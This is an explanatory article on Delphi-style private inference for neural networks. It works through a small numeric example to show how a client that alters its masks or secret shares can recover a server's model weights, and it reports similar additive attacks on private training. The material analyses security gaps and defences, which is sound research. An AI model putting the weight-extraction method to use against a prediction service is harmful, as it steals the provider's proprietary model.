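# How a deviating client can recover model weights from Delphi-style private inference

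## How Delphi-style private inference works

Private inference computes a model's prediction so that the server, which holds the model, does not see the client's input, and the client does not see the model's weights. The usual setting is a prediction service, where a company sells predictions from a neural network it has trained. A customer might want a prediction about a medical scan or home camera footage without showing it to the company. The company could send the customer the network instead, but that would give away what it sells and, as Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan point out in *GAZELLE* (2018), may also reveal information about the people whose data was used in training.

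Delphi is a hybrid protocol for private inference that Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues at UC Berkeley published in 2020. Later work on making private inference faster has used it as a baseline. It uses homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, for the network's linear layers, and garbled circuits, an encrypted form of Boolean logic, for the non-linear ones. Its security proof assumes that both parties follow the protocol exactly. A client that alters its own numbers between layers can work out the weights, and its method depends on which party holds which number at each step of an honest run.

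### The problem, and a network with twelve weights

*Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*, a survey by Mann, Weinert and colleagues, describes a client that holds an input $x$ and a server that holds a network computing a function $f$. The client should learn $f(x)$ while $x$ and $f$ both stay secret. The secret part of $f$ is mostly the weights. Both parties know the number of layers, their sizes and the positions of the activation functions, because they work through the layers together. Gazelle, a system by Juvekar and colleagues, also hides which layers are convolutions and how large their filters are, but its client still learns the number of layers and the number of hidden values in each.

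These networks alternate linear layers with activation functions. A linear layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights (a convolution is also a matrix multiplication, with many zeros and repeated entries). An activation function then acts on each number separately. The most common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last linear layer produces the logits, one raw score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

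A very small network is enough to follow the protocol with actual numbers. It has two inputs, three hidden values and two classes, and it has no biases, the constants that a real layer adds after multiplying:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -3 & 4 \\ 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & -1 \\ 3 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

On the input $(1, 0)$, the first layer gives $(2, -3, 1)$. ReLU turns this into $(2, 0, 1)$, and the second layer gives the logits $(1, 8)$, so the network predicts the second class. The server's secret is the twelve numbers in the two matrices.

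### Splitting a number in two

Protocols like this work with whole numbers modulo a fixed prime, so the server first rounds its fractional weights to fixed-point values. Gazelle uses a prime of about 20 bits. For the small network, 1009 is large enough. The numbers from 505 to 1008 represent negatives, so 1006 means −3.

An additive secret share is one of two random-looking numbers that add up, modulo the prime, to a hidden value. A value $x$ is split by drawing $r$ at random, then giving $r$ to one party and $x - r$ to the other. Suppose the client holds 157 and the server holds 849. The sum is 1006, which is −3 modulo 1009, so the hidden value is −3. The client's 157 carries no information by itself, because it fits every possible hidden value equally well, each with exactly one value of the server's share. The same is true of the server's 849.

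Shares get along well with linear layers. If $M$ is the weight matrix, then

$$Mx = M(x - r) + Mr.$$

A server that holds $M$ and $x - r$ can compute $M(x-r)$ directly, at the speed of an ordinary matrix product. Computing $Mr$ is harder because the server holds $M$, the client holds $r$, and neither may reveal its value to the other.

Delphi needs only linearly homomorphic encryption, which lets the server take encryptions of $a$ and $b$ and compute an encryption of $a + b$, or of $a$ times a number it knows, without the key. These operations are enough to multiply an encrypted vector by a known matrix, so the client encrypts its vector $r$ and the server uses its matrix $M$ to compute an encryption of $Mr$. Mann and colleagues trace the general idea of homomorphic encryption to Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos in the late 1970s. In 2009, Gentry introduced the first scheme that supports both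 addition and multiplication of encrypted numbers without limit. Such encryption still takes a lot of computation to clear the noise that every operation adds to the ciphertext.

The server cannot simply send that back, though. The client knows $r$, and enough pairs of $r$ and $Mr$ determine $M$ by linear algebra. For $W_1$, which has two columns, two runs would normally do, without any cheating on the client's part. The server therefore subtracts a random vector $s$ of its own before replying. The client decrypts $Mr - s$, which looks uniformly random to it, and the server adds $s$ on its own side. The two parties now hold

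$$\underbrace{Mr - s}_{\text{client}} \quad\text{and}\quad \underbrace{M(x-r) + s}_{\text{server}},$$

and these add up to $Mx$. Nobody has seen $Mx$ itself. If the layer has a bias, the server adds it to its own share.

### Why ReLU needs a different tool

The parties can't compute ReLU by applying it to each share separately. With the shares 157 and 849 from the earlier example, this would give 157 and 0 (849 counts as −160), which add up to 157. The correct result is 0, because the hidden value was −3. Whether a hidden value is negative depends on both shares, so the parties need a way to compute on both without showing them to each other.

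Delphi uses garbled circuits, which Andrew Yao introduced in the 1980s. The server acts as the garbler and the client as the evaluator. The garbler writes the function as a circuit of logic gates and draws two random strings, called labels, for each wire, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. For each gate, it prepares an encrypted truth table. Someone with one label for each input wire can decrypt exactly one entry, which is the correct label for the output wire. The evaluator works through the circuit gate by gate and ends up with labels for the output bits, without learning what the intermediate labels stand for.

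The evaluator needs a label for each of its input bits. If it asked the garbler for the label of a 1, the garbler would learn that the bit is 1. But if the garbler sent both labels for every wire, the evaluator could run the circuit on as many inputs as it liked and compare the results. Oblivious transfer avoids both problems by giving a receiver only one of two messages without the sender learning which. A single transfer requires fairly slow public-key cryptography, but a technique called OT extension turns a small number of these base transfers into a very large number of fast ones.

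### Preprocessing

Delphi has a preprocessing phase, which the parties can run before the client has an input, and an online phase. *Characterizing and Optimizing End-to-End Systems for Private Inference* (Garimella, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2022) measures the protocol's overhead and restates its steps. Below, $M_i$ is the weight matrix of layer $i$, $x_i$ is the layer's input and $y_i = M_i x_i$ is its output. Preprocessing goes as follows.

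1. The client generates encryption keys and sends the server the public one. For each linear layer, the client draws a random mask $r_i$, as long as the layer's input, and the server draws a random $s_i$, as long as its output.
2. The client encrypts every $r_i$ and sends the ciphertexts. The server returns an encryption of $M_i r_i - s_i$ for each layer, and the client decrypts and stores the results.
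3. For each ReLU layer, the server garbles a circuit that takes the server's share of $y_i$, the client's share of $y_i$ and the client's next mask $r_{i+1}$. The circuit adds the two shares, applies ReLU and subtracts $r_{i+1}$.
4. The server sends the garbled circuit. By oblivious transfer, the client obtains the labels for its own two inputs, $M_i r_i - s_i$ and $r_{i+1}$.

In the small network, $M_1 = W_1$ and $M_2 = W_2$. Suppose the client draws $r_1 = (417, 88)$ and the server draws $s_1 = (305, 962, 51)$. Modulo 1009, $W_1 r_1$ is $(746, 110, 857)$, and the client decrypts $W_1 r_1 - s_1 = (441, 157, 806)$. For the second layer, let $r_2 = (640, 73, 911)$ and $s_2 = (230, 518)$. Then $W_2 r_2$ is $(884, 642)$, and the client decrypts $W_2 r_2 - s_2 = (654, 124)$.

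A number below 1009 takes ten bits, so for each of the three hidden values the client needs twenty labels, ten for its share and ten for its entry of $r_2$. This makes sixty oblivious transfers in all. An honest client picks the labels for the exact numbers it decrypted in step 2 and for the same $r_2$ it encrypted in that step. The server does not learn which labels the client picks, so it cannot tell whether the client was honest.

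Everything produced in this phase can be used safely for only one query. If the client used the same $r_1$ for two different inputs, the server could subtract the two masked vectors and learn how the inputs differ. Reusing a garbled circuit is also unsafe, because an evaluator that obtained both labels of a wire over two runs could decrypt table entries that it should never see.

### The online phase

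Once the client has its input, the protocol moves quickly through the layers.

1. The client sends $x_1 - r_1$ to the server.
2. The server computes $M_i(x_i - r_i) + s_i$, its share of the linear layer's output. The client already holds the matching share from preprocessing and does nothing.
3. The server sends the labels for its share. The client evaluates the garbled circuit and sends the output labels back, and the server decodes them to get $x_{i+1} - r_{i+1}$.
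4. The parties repeat steps 2 and 3 until the last linear layer. There the server sends its share to the client, which adds its own and reads the logits.

The server has to do the decoding in step 3. The client knows the mask $r_{i+1}$, so if it could read the circuit's output, it could add the mask back and see the network's hidden values. It can't read the output because it holds labels that only the server can decode.

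For the input $(1, 0)$, the client sends $(1 - 417,\ 0 - 88)$, which is $(593, 921)$ modulo 1009. The server multiplies this by $W_1$, adds $s_1$ and gets $(570, 849, 204)$. In the second position the circuit adds 849 and 157, finds 1006, recognises a negative number, replaces it with 0 and subtracts 73, so that the server receives 936. At the end of the second layer the server holds $(356, 893)$ and sends it over. The whole run looks like this:

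| Hidden value | Client's share | Server's share | Sum modulo 1009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (417, 88) | (593, 921) | (1, 0) |
| Output of first linear layer | (441, 157, 806) | (570, 849, 204) | (2, 1006, 1), that is (2, −3, 1) |
| After ReLU | (640, 73, 911) | (371, 936, 99) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Logits | (654, 124) | (356, 893) | (1, 8) |

Nothing in the client's column depends on its input, so the client can compute all four entries in advance, as it does in Delphi. The server's column does change with $x$, but the masks make every entry look random to the server. The only sums in the last column that exist during the run are the input, which the client already knows, and the logits, which it computes in the last step.

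The protocol can end by opening the logits, or the parties can run a further secure computation that finds the largest logit and gives the client only its position. Chen and Fan assume the second ending in *SEEK* (2022), since a bare class label is the least that a useful classifier can return. In the example, the client would then learn "second class" but not the logits 1 and 8.

### What preprocessing costs

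The online phase is fast because the slow steps happen earlier, but those steps must be repeated for every query. Garimella and colleagues report that homomorphic encryption is four to six orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation. For ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on TinyImageNet images, they found that sending the ReLU circuits can take up to 11 minutes and computing them up to 21. The client must also store the garbled circuits until it uses them, and the offline material totals tens of gigabytes, so a phone has room for few queries or none. When requests keep arriving, there is often too little idle time to finish preprocessing in advance, and the client has to wait for it.

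Garimella and colleagues propose swapping the roles in the garbled circuit, so that the client garbles and the server stores and evaluates. This cuts the client's storage by a factor of five. They also propose that the server process all the layers at once during preprocessing, which is possible because the ciphertexts of different layers do not depend on one another. Together with a better split of wireless bandwidth between upload and download, these changes made an average inference 1.8 times as fast.

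### How Gazelle differs

Gazelle came two years before Delphi, and the slides *DELPHI*, by Lehmkuhl, Srinivasan and colleagues, present it as Delphi's starting point. Gazelle uses the same techniques but performs the homomorphic encryption in the online phase.

At the start, the client's share is the whole input and the server's share is zero. For each linear layer, the client encrypts its current share and sends it to the server. The server adds its own share under the encryption to get an encryption of the layer's true input, then multiplies that by the weights. It adds a random mask and sends the ciphertext back, which the client decrypts to get its share of the output. In the small network, the client would encrypt $(1, 0)$ and the server would compute an encryption of $(2, -3, 1)$. If the server's mask were $(439, 160, 805)$, the client would decrypt the result to get $(441, 157, 806)$,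 the same share as in the Delphi run.

A garbled circuit then takes both shares, recovers the hidden value modulo the prime, applies ReLU and adds a fresh mask. In Gazelle, the server supplies this mask and the client reads the masked result, while Delphi reverses these roles. A Gazelle client therefore finishes each ReLU layer with a new unencrypted share, which it encrypts and sends to the server for the next linear layer. This fresh encryption discards the noise that built up during the previous layer's arithmetic, so the network's depth is no longer a problem for the encryption scheme.

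In 2018, Gazelle took 30 milliseconds on a small network for handwritten digits, while CryptoNets, an earlier system that ran the whole network under homomorphic encryption, took 297.5 seconds. On larger networks, Gazelle's online encryption becomes the bottleneck. Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that Gazelle takes about 82 seconds and 600 megabytes per inference on the 32-layer network ResNet-32. Delphi moves the encryption into preprocessing, and they report about 13 seconds and 350 megabytes for its online phase. The server's online work on a linear layer is then an ordinary matrix product, which can run on a graphics processor.

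The move also changes when the client handles its shares. A Gazelle client handles them in plain form twice per layer during the query, once when they enter the circuit and once when they leave it. A Delphi client enters its numbers into the circuits during preprocessing, and during the query it sends one masked input and then only labels.

### Replacing some of the ReLUs

After that change, most of the remaining online overhead comes from the garbled circuits. The Gazelle paper reports that a thousand ReLUs took about 7.1 megabytes of communication, offline and online together, or about 7,100 bytes per hidden value. Squaring 2,048 hidden values with homomorphic encryption took 0.093 megabytes, or about 45 bytes each. Delphi therefore lets the server replace some ReLUs with quadratic polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication.

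Adding shares is easy and multiplying them is not, so Delphi uses a device called a Beaver triple: random numbers $a$, $b$ and $c = ab$, of which each party holds shares and neither knows the values. The parties prepare the triples offline. To square a hidden value $y$ online, they reveal $d = y - a$ and $e = y - b$ to each other, which gives nothing away because $a$ and $b$ are random. Then

$$y^2 = (a + d)(b + e) = c + ae + bd + de.$$

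Since $d$ and $e$ are now public, each party can compute its share of the right-hand side alone, and one of them adds $de$. For example, if $y = -3$, $a = 20$ and $b = 7$, then $d = -23$ and $e = -10$, and the terms sum to $140 - 200 - 161 + 230 = 9$. The rest of a quadratic polynomial is linear, so it requires no communication.

The parties must then convert these shares to the form the next linear layer expects, in which the server holds $x_{i+1} - r_{i+1}$. In a ReLU layer, the garbled circuit does this conversion. In a quadratic layer, the client does its part online in plain arithmetic. *AESPA* (2022), a paper on polynomial activations, describes how the client subtracts $r_{i+1}$ from its share and sends the result to the server, which adds its own share.

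Quadratic activations reduce accuracy because networks that contain them are harder to train. To limit this loss, Delphi's planner takes a network with ReLUs throughout and a minimum accuracy, searches for versions in which some layers are quadratic, and retrains them. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that the most efficient version of ResNet-32 lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. Removing ReLUs without replacing them lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. With both changes together, Mishra and colleagues report predictions 22 times faster than the best earlier system.

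The planner and the protocol are open source in mc2-project's *Delphi*, which its developers describe as an academic prototype that is not ready for production use. The planner runs its search before any client connects. When a query starts, both parties know which layers use ReLU and which are quadratic, and the server's weights are the only part of the network the client doesn't know.

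## What a semi-honest security proof covers

Mishra and colleagues claim "semi-honest simulation-based security" for Delphi. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A simulation-based proof, the standard kind, shows that those messages reveal nothing to that party beyond its proper output. Delphi's proof is correct, but it does not cover a client that changes even one number between two layers.

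### Real and ideal runs

The client always learns something about the weights, because every prediction depends on them, and it may know a good deal beforehand, such as the size of each layer. Security therefore can't quite be defined as the client learning nothing about the weights. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) explains how cryptographers avoid this difficulty by comparing two runs.

A security proof compares a real run, in which the client and the server exchange the protocol's messages, with an ideal run, in which they use a third party that both trust completely. The client sends the third party an input $x$, the server sends it the weights $W$, and it returns the prediction $f_W(x)$ only to the client. The ideal run is secure by definition, because the client sees only the prediction. A real protocol counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they could not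 learn from the ideal run.

The proof consists of a program called a simulator. Suppose the attacker controls the client, making it the "corrupted party". The simulator gets what the client has in the ideal run, $x$ and $f_W(x)$, and has to produce a fake copy of the client's view, which consists of its input, its random choices and every message it receives. If no efficient program can tell fake views from real ones, the messages don't help the client learn more about $W$ than $x$ and $f_W(x)$ already reveal, because the client could have run the simulator itself and obtained something just as good.

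### The two definitions

For a semi-honest client, then, there must be an efficient simulator $S$ such that

$$S(x, f_W(x)) \approx \text{view}(x, W) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } W.$$

The sign $\approx$ means computational indistinguishability. An efficient program that tries to recognise real views may answer "real" slightly more often for one side than for the other, but the gap must shrink faster than $1/p(n)$ for every polynomial $p$ as the security parameter $n$, roughly the key length, grows. A second simulator does the same for the server, and the protocol must also compute the right prediction. (For functions with random outputs, the definition has to compare views and outputs jointly. A network's prediction is deterministic, so the separate requirements are enough.)

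This simulator can rely on $x$ because a semi-honest client is certain to use it. A malicious party may send any messages it likes, and the input it started with may play no part in them. The malicious definition therefore compares complete runs. For every efficient attacker $A$ in the real run, there must be an efficient attacker $S$ in the ideal run such that

$$\text{ideal}_S(x, W) \approx \text{real}_A(x, W),$$

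where each side stands for the attacker's output together with the honest party's output. In private inference the server has no output, so for a corrupted client the definition is almost entirely about what the attacker can learn.

| | Semi-honest client | Malicious client |
|---|---|---|
| Real run | Follows every step, with its given input and properly random choices | Sends any messages |
| Ideal run | Sends $x$ | Sends any $x'$ of the right length, or stops the run |
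| What the simulator has | $x$ and $f_W(x)$ | The attacker's messages, and $f_W(x')$ once it has sent $x'$ |
| What the simulator does | Writes out a view by itself | Plays the server against the attacker, works out $x'$ from the messages and makes its replies fit $f_W(x')$ |

Working out $x'$ is called input extraction, and it has no equivalent in a semi-honest proof. It requires the proof to assign a definite input to whatever the attacker did.

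A protocol can be secure against malicious parties and still be insecure against semi-honest ones, as Hazay and Lindell (2010) point out in *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security*. Suppose Alice holds a bit $a$, Bob holds a bit $b$, and Bob should learn only whether both are 1. In one protocol, Alice sends $a$ to Bob. This is secure against a malicious Bob, because in the ideal run he could have sent 1 in place of $b$ and learned $a$ anyway. But a semi-honest Bob must use his real input, so when $b = 0$ the simulator has only the answer 0 and can't determine which bit Alice sent, which makes the protocol insecure. Hazay and Lindell fix the mismatch by letting a semi-honest party change its input before the run starts.

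### The argument for a corrupted Delphi client

Delphi's simulator has to generate everything the server sends without access to the weights. It starts with the linear layers, where an honest client decrypts $M_i r_i - s_i$ for each layer $i$. The server's mask $s_i$ makes this vector uniformly random whatever $M_i$ is, so the simulator can draw a random vector $u_i$, encrypt it with the client's public key and send that instead.

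The proof assumes that the client generated its key properly and that its ciphertexts are proper encryptions of the masks $r_i$. Homomorphic operations leave traces in a ciphertext's noise, and the usual guarantee that the server's reply hides $M_i$ covers only replies to well-formed ciphertexts.

Someone who holds only one label per input wire can't distinguish a real garbled circuit from a fake one whose tables always give the same output labels, whatever the input. The Delphi client can't decode the output labels, so the simulator can pick them at random without knowing the hidden values.

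The argument here depends on the client's honesty in two ways. First, the client must hold only one label per wire, which a semi-honest oblivious transfer does not enforce. Lindell gives an example in which the receiver should prepare two values and know how to invert a certain function on only one of them. A receiver that prepares both values so that it can invert the function on each learns both messages, and the sender can't detect it. Second, the client must choose the labels for $u_i$, the share it decrypted, and for $r_{i+1}$, its next mask.

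The last message is the server's share of the logits. The simulator has the logits because they are the client's output, and it chose the client's share itself, so it subtracts that share from the logits and sends the result. In the small network with input $(1, 0)$ and logits $(1, 8)$, suppose the simulator drew $(90, 45)$ as the client's last share. It sends $(1 - 90,\ 8 - 45)$, which is $(920, 972)$ modulo 1009, and the client adds the two shares to get $(1, 8)$, even though the simulator has used neither $W_1$ nor $W_2$.

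This last step works only if the two parties' shares have always added up to the hidden values of an honest run, so the mask $r_{i+1}$ that the client entered must be the one it encrypted for the next linear layer.

Suppose the client deviates from the protocol in only one entry. In the small network, it encrypts the mask $r_2 = (640, 73, 911)$ but picks circuit labels for 72 instead of 73 in the second position. The circuit then subtracts 72, so the server receives 937 instead of 936. Both numbers look random to the server. The client's stored share still corresponds to the mask 73, so the second layer acts on the hidden values $(2, 1, 1)$ instead of $(2, 0, 1)$. The server's last message becomes $(358, 892)$, and the client reads the logits $(3, 7)$.

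The simulator's recipe would still produce $(1, 8)$. To correct this, the simulator would have to know that the logits change by $(2, -1)$, which is the second column of $W_2$ and part of the server's secret. The proof is correct, but it covers only clients that enter 73. More generally, Lindell points out that semi-honest security guarantees nothing once the corrupted party deviates at all from honest behaviour.

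A stronger oblivious transfer would not close this gap. *Don't Eject the Impostor* (Brüggemann, Schick and colleagues, 2024) notes that Yao's original garbled-circuit protocol is fairly easy to protect against a malicious evaluator by using an oblivious transfer that is secure against a malicious receiver. But in Yao's protocol a single circuit computes the whole function, and the evaluator's choices in the transfer are its input, which it is free to choose. Delphi has a separate circuit for each ReLU layer, and the client's choices there are supposed to repeat numbers from another step. The oblivious transfer does not check that they do, so it would accept either 72 or 73.

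### Unusual inputs and altered hidden values

A client can also try to learn about the model by asking for predictions on strange inputs, such as random noise or pixel values far outside the normal range. No proof of this kind rules that out, even in the malicious model, because the trusted party in the ideal run computes $f_W(x')$ for any $x'$ of the right length. Some deviations in Delphi are equivalent to choosing a different input. For example, if the client encrypts one mask for the first layer and subtracts a different one from its input, the server computes exactly what it would in an honest run on another input.

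Lindell's tutorial describes composition theorems under which a secure protocol stays secure when the parties run it many times in sequence. A client that makes a thousand queries to a protocol with malicious security therefore gets at most a thousand predictions on inputs of its choice. It may be able to infer a lot from them, but it could infer just as much from the same predictions if the trusted party had supplied them.

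The change from 73 to 72 is different, because a client can't ask the trusted party to add 1 to the second hidden value. It also can't produce the same hidden values by choosing a different input. For the first layer to output $(2, 1, 1)$, the first two values require the input $(1.8, 1.6)$, which makes the third value 9.8 instead of 1. Some other input might give the logits $(3, 7)$, but an attacker in the ideal run doesn't know the weights and so can't tell which input to send.

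Lindell's lecture slides *Security against Malicious Adversaries* (2015) list wrong shares and arbitrary inputs to oblivious transfer among the things that can go wrong with malicious parties. They also present a general remedy, the GMW compiler. Each party commits to its input and randomness, then proves with every message that it computed the message correctly, without revealing anything else. A malicious party can then do roughly what a semi-honest party could do if allowed to replace its input. A malicious client could still query the model on random noise, but it could no longer enter 72 after encrypting 73. The proofs are computationally demanding, since for garbled circuits they must show that the entire circuit was constructed correctly.

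### Security up to additive attacks

The client's cheating in the example was limited to adding a number of its choice to a value it couldn't see. Genkin, Ishai and colleagues studied this kind of cheating in general in *Circuits Resilient to Additive Attacks with Applications to Secure Computation* (2015; conference version 2014). They describe a computation as an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications joined by wires. In an additive attack, the cheater adds a fixed number to each wire without seeing the value on it.

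They found that in several simple protocols with semi-honest security, including versions of the 1980s protocols BGW and GMW, any cheating strategy amounts to an attack of this kind, even though nobody designed these protocols to resist cheating. In the ideal run, the cheater may send the trusted party a list of errors along with its input, and the trusted party adds the errors while it computes the function.

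This limit doesn't hold for every protocol. *Efficient Multi-Party Computation* (Genkin, Ishai and Polychroniadou) shows that in some faster protocols, which pack several values into one sharing, a cheater can also add limited linear combinations of hidden values. The original result doesn't cover Delphi either, because Delphi relies on encryption and garbled circuits. But if those components remain secure, Delphi's shares behave like those in the protocols the original result covers: adding $e$ to one share adds $e$ to the hidden value.

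Additive errors are enough to expose weights because the client sees the output. Let $h$ be the hidden values that enter the last linear layer $W_2$. An honest query returns $W_2 h$, and a second query on the same input with an error $e$ returns $W_2(h + e)$. The difference is

$$W_2(h + e) - W_2 h = W_2 e.$$

The client chose $e$, so it can recover a column of the weight matrix by setting one entry of $e$ to 1 and the rest to 0, without knowing $h$. With $e = (0, 1, 0)$, the difference is the $(2, -1)$ of the example. A client limited to additive errors would learn nothing from the logits if they went only to somebody else. A client that receives only the class label learns less from each query, but the label still depends on the weights and on the errors the client chose. For their own application, Brüggemann and colleagues reject protocols that only limit the client to additive errors,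 reasoning that a malicious client can still obtain the weights.

Genkin and colleagues use the limit as a first step. They convert a circuit into a slightly larger randomised one, called an AMD circuit, and run the same simple protocol on that. Whatever errors $a$ the cheater adds to its wires, the result is statistically close to

$$f(x + a_{\text{in}}) + a_{\text{out}},$$

where $a_{\text{in}}$ does not depend on $x$ and $a_{\text{out}}$ may be random but does not depend on $x$ either. For private inference this would be harmless. The first term is a prediction on another input, which the ideal run permits, and the second only spoils the client's own result.

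But this doesn't carry over easily to a hybrid protocol. The statistical error in their theorem grows with the number of gates divided by the size of the field, the set of numbers in which the circuit computes. With a prime of about 20 bits, as in Gazelle, the field has around a million elements, so the bound guarantees nothing for networks with many millions of multiplications. Genkin, Ishai and Polychroniadou later removed the dependence on circuit size, but the field must still be large. For Boolean circuits, the kind that garbled circuits evaluate, the 2015 paper guarantees only that the output is correct or the decoder detects tampering, and whether it detects tampering may reveal something about the secret values.

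### Attacks on training

Private training has the same gap. In *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) attacked protocols that train a model on secret data. (MPC stands for secure multiparty computation, and "passive" means semi-honest.) In their main setting, outside clients split their data into shares and several servers train the model on the shares, so that no server sees the data. The attacker controls some of the servers and may only add errors. When the servers multiply hidden values $x$ and $y$, the attacker can change the result to $xy + \varepsilon$, but must choose $\varepsilon$ without knowing $x$ or $y$. Jagielski and colleagues chose this restriction so that the attacks would apply to nearly all passive protocols.

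Activation functions make blind errors much more useful to an attacker, who could otherwise do little with them except ruin the model. The paper says people have considered passive security sufficient partly because these errors are hard to turn into useful attacks. If the attacker adds a large constant to the input of a ReLU, the output is positive for almost any hidden value, and if the attacker subtracts the constant instead, the output is 0. The paper credits this trick to earlier work on inference. The attacker can also flip the single bit that indicates whether a number is positive, which makes ReLU keep the negative numbers instead. Softmax, which converts logits to probabilities, often ends with a multiplication, so the attacker can add any vector to the probabilities.

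These errors then reach the gradient, the vector that determines how training changes the weights. In logistic regression, a simple classifier, the gradient for one example is $(p - y)x$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, $y$ the correct label and $x$ the input. By adding an error to the final product, the attacker adds a chosen vector to the gradient and can push the weights in a chosen direction without knowing their current values. Jagielski and colleagues developed strategies to shift, zero and scale gradients, which could corrupt a model's behaviour, make it less fair and leak private training data. Some of the attacks reconstructed exact training examples.

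The paper puts the risk of detection at essentially zero. Its experiments were simulations that applied the errors directly to ordinary floating-point training on various datasets and models. They are evidence for what the errors do to a model, while the claim that a cheating server can introduce those errors comes from analysing the protocols. This division seems reasonable because additive errors are well understood, and the paper argues that the fixed-point arithmetic of real protocols would make little difference.

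### Reputation and the client-malicious setting

People who defend semi-honest protocols often argue that a company will follow the protocol even if nothing forces it to, because it would lose customers if caught tampering with a computation. *How To Simulate It* describes a setting where semi-honest security can be enough, in which the parties essentially trust each other and only want to make sure that no record of their inputs ends up elsewhere. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* proposes an intermediate model for parties that are willing to cheat but don't want to be caught.

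But reputation deters cheating only if someone notices it and knows whom to blame. Nobody notices the training attacks. A subtle attack can leave the finished model's accuracy on test data largely intact, so checking accuracy, the obvious safeguard, can miss it. In the Delphi example, the server receives 937 instead of 936 and can't tell that the value is wrong.

The clients of a prediction service may have little reputation to lose. Brüggemann and colleagues describe a credit-scoring provider whose clients are online shops that want to check new customers. They assume that the provider is semi-honest, because it is an established company with a reputation to protect and the means to secure its systems, but they consider it a strong assumption that every client is. One dishonest client is enough to expose the model, and if accounts are anonymous and cheap, a client that loses one can open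 another.

*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues), a follow-up to Delphi by an overlapping team, introduced a model for this situation called client-malicious security. A protocol is secure in this model if it satisfies the malicious definition when the attacker controls the client and the semi-honest definition when the attacker controls the server. The model avoids the overhead of protecting the client against a cheating server, which full malicious security would require. Chandran, Gupta and colleagues adopted the same model for a later protocol.

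Trusting the server is still an assumption, and it calls for caution because the cheaters in the training attacks are servers, which reputation is supposed to keep honest. The assumption is more plausible for one known company than for everyone who opens an account. The security model makes no such assumption about the client. Whatever the client sends, a simulator must be able to turn its messages into a single input $x'$ or stop the run, and a mask that is 73 in one step and 72 in the next does not correspond to any $x'$.

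## Which protocol steps a deviating client can alter

Besides entering 72 after encrypting 73, a Delphi client can change the number it enters as its share of a linear layer's output, the labels it sends back after evaluating a circuit, and the values it opens in a quadratic layer. Together, these changes let the client add any number to a hidden value just before an activation function and any other number just after it, without the server being able to tell.

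### Delphi's messages in order

| What the client sends | Phase | What a change does | Can the server notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted mask $r_i$ | Preprocessing | Shifts the input of linear layer $i$ | No |
| Label choices for its share of $y_i$ | Preprocessing | Shifts $y_i$ before the activation | No |
| Label choices for the next mask $r_{i+1}$ | Preprocessing | Shifts the activation's output | No |
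| Masked input $x_1 - r_1$ | Online | Replaces the input with another one | No |
| Output labels of a garbled circuit | Online | Produces an invalid label | Yes, if it compares labels |
| Shares of $d$ and $e$ in a quadratic layer | Online | Shifts one or both factors of the square | No |
| Masked result of a quadratic layer | Online | Shifts the activation's output | No |

The client draws its masks at random, so it gains nothing by swapping one mask for another and using the new one everywhere. A shift arises when it uses two different numbers where the protocol expects one. Let $z$ be the output of a ReLU layer. Suppose the client enters the mask $\rho$ into that layer's circuit but encrypts $r$ for the next linear layer, which has the matrix $M$. The server receives $z - \rho$ and computes $M(z - \rho) + s$, while the client has decrypted $Mr - s$. Their shares add up to

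$$M(z - \rho) + s + Mr - s = M\bigl(z + (r - \rho)\bigr).$$

If the client encrypts the mask $r$ but enters $\rho$, the layer acts on $z + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon = r - \rho$. For example, if the client encrypts 73 and enters 72, $\varepsilon$ is 1. Changing the encrypted mask has the same effect as changing the entered one, because $\varepsilon$ depends only on the difference between them.

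The first linear layer is the exception, because two different masks there only amount to a different choice of input.

The client's share of a linear layer's output is even easier to alter. An honest client picks the labels for the share $c$ it decrypted. If a deviating client picks the labels for $c + \delta$ instead, the circuit adds the server's share and gets $y + \delta$. In the small network, the client's second share is 157 and the server's is 849, which add up to 1006, or −3 modulo 1009. If the client enters 161 instead, the circuit gets 1010, which is 1 modulo 1009, and ReLU leaves it unchanged.

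The oblivious transfer accepts 161 just as it accepts 72. (The client's ten labels can also spell out 1009 to 1023, which are not valid shares, so a careful circuit has to deal with those too.)

### What garbling protects

The labels that the client sends back after evaluating a circuit are much harder to alter because of a property called authenticity. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) defines it for a later protocol built to resist malicious clients. A client with a garbled circuit and one label for each input wire can't find the label for the opposite output bit, which looks random to it. The server made the circuit and knows both valid labels for every output bit, so it can reject a made-up label, and the client achieves nothing beyond stopping the run.

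The server has to compare the full label it receives with the two valid labels. Many garbling schemes use an optimisation called point-and-permute, in which a single bit distinguishes the two labels. A server that checked only this bit would decode an honest client's message correctly, but it would also accept a label with that bit flipped. Xu and colleagues have the client send a hash of the output labels with the result, which the server accepts only if the hash matches.

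Lehmkuhl and colleagues conclude that garbled circuits already protect Delphi's online phase against a malicious client, and they focus their changes on preprocessing. This seems right for ReLU layers. In a pure ReLU network, the only other thing a client sends online is its masked input, which it may choose freely. But the authenticity of garbled circuits guarantees only that the output matches the numbers the client entered. If the client enters a wrong number, the circuit correctly computes ReLU of the wrong hidden value, and the labels are still valid.

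Authenticity also requires that the client hold only one label per input wire. A client that cheated in a weak oblivious transfer and got both labels for each bit of its share could go beyond shifting a value and recover $y$ in a single query. It could evaluate the same circuit on $c + \delta$ for many values of $\delta$ and compare the output labels. While $y + \delta$ is negative, ReLU gives 0 and the output labels stay the same. They change once $y + \delta$ becomes positive, so the value of $\delta$ at which they change reveals $y$. Xu and colleagues therefore require an oblivious transfer that is secure against a malicious receiver.

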